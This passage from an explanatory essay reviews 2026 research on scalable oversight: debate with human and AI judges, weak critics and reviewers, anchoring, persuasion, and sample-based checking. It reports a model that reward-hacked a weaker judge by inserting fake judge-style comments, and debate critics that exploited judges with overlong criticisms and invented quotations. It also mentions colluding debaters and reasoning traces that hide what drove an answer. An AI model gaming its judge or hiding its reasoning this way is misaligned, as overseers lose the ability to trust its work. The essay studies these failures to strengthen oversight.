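The judges in both of those experiments were AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person picked one of two statements about a development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the people began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

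The share of participants who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single AI adviser that argued for one side, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The whole project had 507 human participants, but the percentages for debate fit a group of only 92, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. The improvement is significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than chance. Confidence was a useful guide, since 75% of the people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right.

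Groups did better. When small groups voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident members' votes, the share of right answers rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question with each other after the debate did not help people further.

Of the three AI judges, only GPT-5.2 improved, from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All three started with far more knowledge of the topics than the people had, so they had less to gain. Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more accurate than the people.

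Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to hold a mistaken belief, to imitate people who start out wrong. The debates then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. This is weak evidence that AI judges can't correct themselves, because a model told to hold a false belief may keep it just to follow instructions.

The debate rules probably explain part of the conflict between these experiments. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with a right answer, while in the other two, a capable model always had to argue for a wrong one. The judges also had different things to check. A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, but can't test a claim about aviation policy in the 1970s that way. People who knew little about the topics could still learn something from hearing both sides.

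### Who gives the final answer

A weaker agent can also comment on the stronger one's work and let the stronger one decide how to respond. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticise the answer, and the strong one revise it. The weak model could point out that the argument seemed incomplete, or that the strong model had missed a condition, without knowing the right answer.

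| Task | Strong model's first answer | After a weak model's comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following detailed instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Competition maths | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain was large only for following instructions. On the competition maths test, the improvement was two problems out of 60. Jin and colleagues didn't have the strong model revise its answers without a comment, so some or all of the gain may have come from the second attempt.

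They then used the comments for training, so that the strong model would do better without them. Its average score for following instructions rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. In science it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. For training, Jin and colleagues kept only the comments that led to an answer they knew was right. A weak overseer couldn't choose comments this way for a question nobody had answered yet.

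Letting a weaker model make the final decision on an answer often makes the result worse. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs drawn from 12 models on maths, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. One model answered each question, and the other either kept or corrected the answer. Each pair also swapped roles, giving 96 arrangements. Only nine did better than the pair's stronger model working alone.

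When the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's answers, the result was significantly worse than the original answers in 22 of 48 cases and better in eight. In seven of those eight, the two models' accuracy differed by no more than seven points. When the stronger model reviewed the weaker model's answers, the result was much better than those answers, but on average 3.1 points worse than when the stronger model worked alone.

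Zhang and Shrestha blame *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever one has just read. In one example, the models had to count the whole numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 on its own, but after reading Llama's list it copied the omission and answered 10.

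When the reviewer could solve a problem alone and the other model had got it wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with the stronger model as reviewer, and 17% with the weaker one. Asking reviewers to write down their own answer first didn't solve this if they could already see the other model's answer. A simple method of choosing between the two models' independent answers was cheaper than review and 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate. So villagers who want to check the engineer's estimate of the river's depth should measure the river before they read the estimate.

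The results of Jin and colleagues and of Zhang and Shrestha are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A strong model that revises its own work can ignore a bad comment, but when a weak reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one, nobody corrects it. Letting the engineer make the revisions protects the villagers only if the engineer wants to get the bridge right, because an engineer hiding a defect could ignore good comments as easily as bad ones.

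### Training against a judge

A judge faces a harder test when a model trains against it, because the model has thousands of chances to find the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge did not change during training and never saw the correct answers.

When the model simply gave solutions to the judge, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward is for. It added comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained these fake comments.

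In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy instead of losing it. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping that accuracy may matter more than the two extra points, because without the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

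The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but a critic may need more words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge without some restrictions.

They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The critic then invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply to the critic restored most of the lost accuracy. A reply made no difference with the normal judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that further rounds add little, since their successful judges did their own checking.

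In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to recognise right and wrong solutions well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. A truthful expert on one side therefore isn't enough if the judge is stubborn or inconsistent. The gap in ability was also modest, since the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, and mathematics gives a judge more to check than most subjects do.

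### Persuasion and quantity

Debate depends on true arguments being more convincing than false ones, and AI systems are becoming very convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't show that AI can make falsehoods as convincing as truths, since a canvasser can raise money without saying anything false. But it gives villagers less reason to take feeling convinced by an engineer as a sign that the engineer is right.

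A second persuasive AI arguing the other side may offset some of the first one's influence, which is one argument for using debate rather than a single adviser. Debate gives little protection if the two AIs work together or if the false side is easier to argue.

Overseers can also read the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. This check has become less reliable, because the written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer.

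Even a good check is useless if nobody has time to carry it out. Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers could produce experiments, code and decisions faster than people can review them, and that a company able to oversee this work might still decide not to pay for the oversight. Time pressure can also make reviewers careless, which may be why the software developers approved more and more code without comment.

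Chan and colleagues offer a more hopeful comparison with compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Compilers let people write far more complex software than they could in machine instructions, and the software still mostly does what they intended. Better tools might similarly let people oversee more AI work without reading all of it. But people can learn to rely on a compiler because it does the same narrow job every time, and they may not be able to rely on an AI researcher in the same way if it keeps trying new things.

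Checking a random sample can save a lot of time, but it works much better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose an engineer produces 1,000 drawings for a bridge and the villagers can check 20. If a tenth of the drawings contain a fault, the villagers have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If a single drawing contains an error that would make the bridge collapse, they have a 2% chance of finding it. They would do better to check the parts that hold the bridge up, but they may need an engineer to identify those parts.
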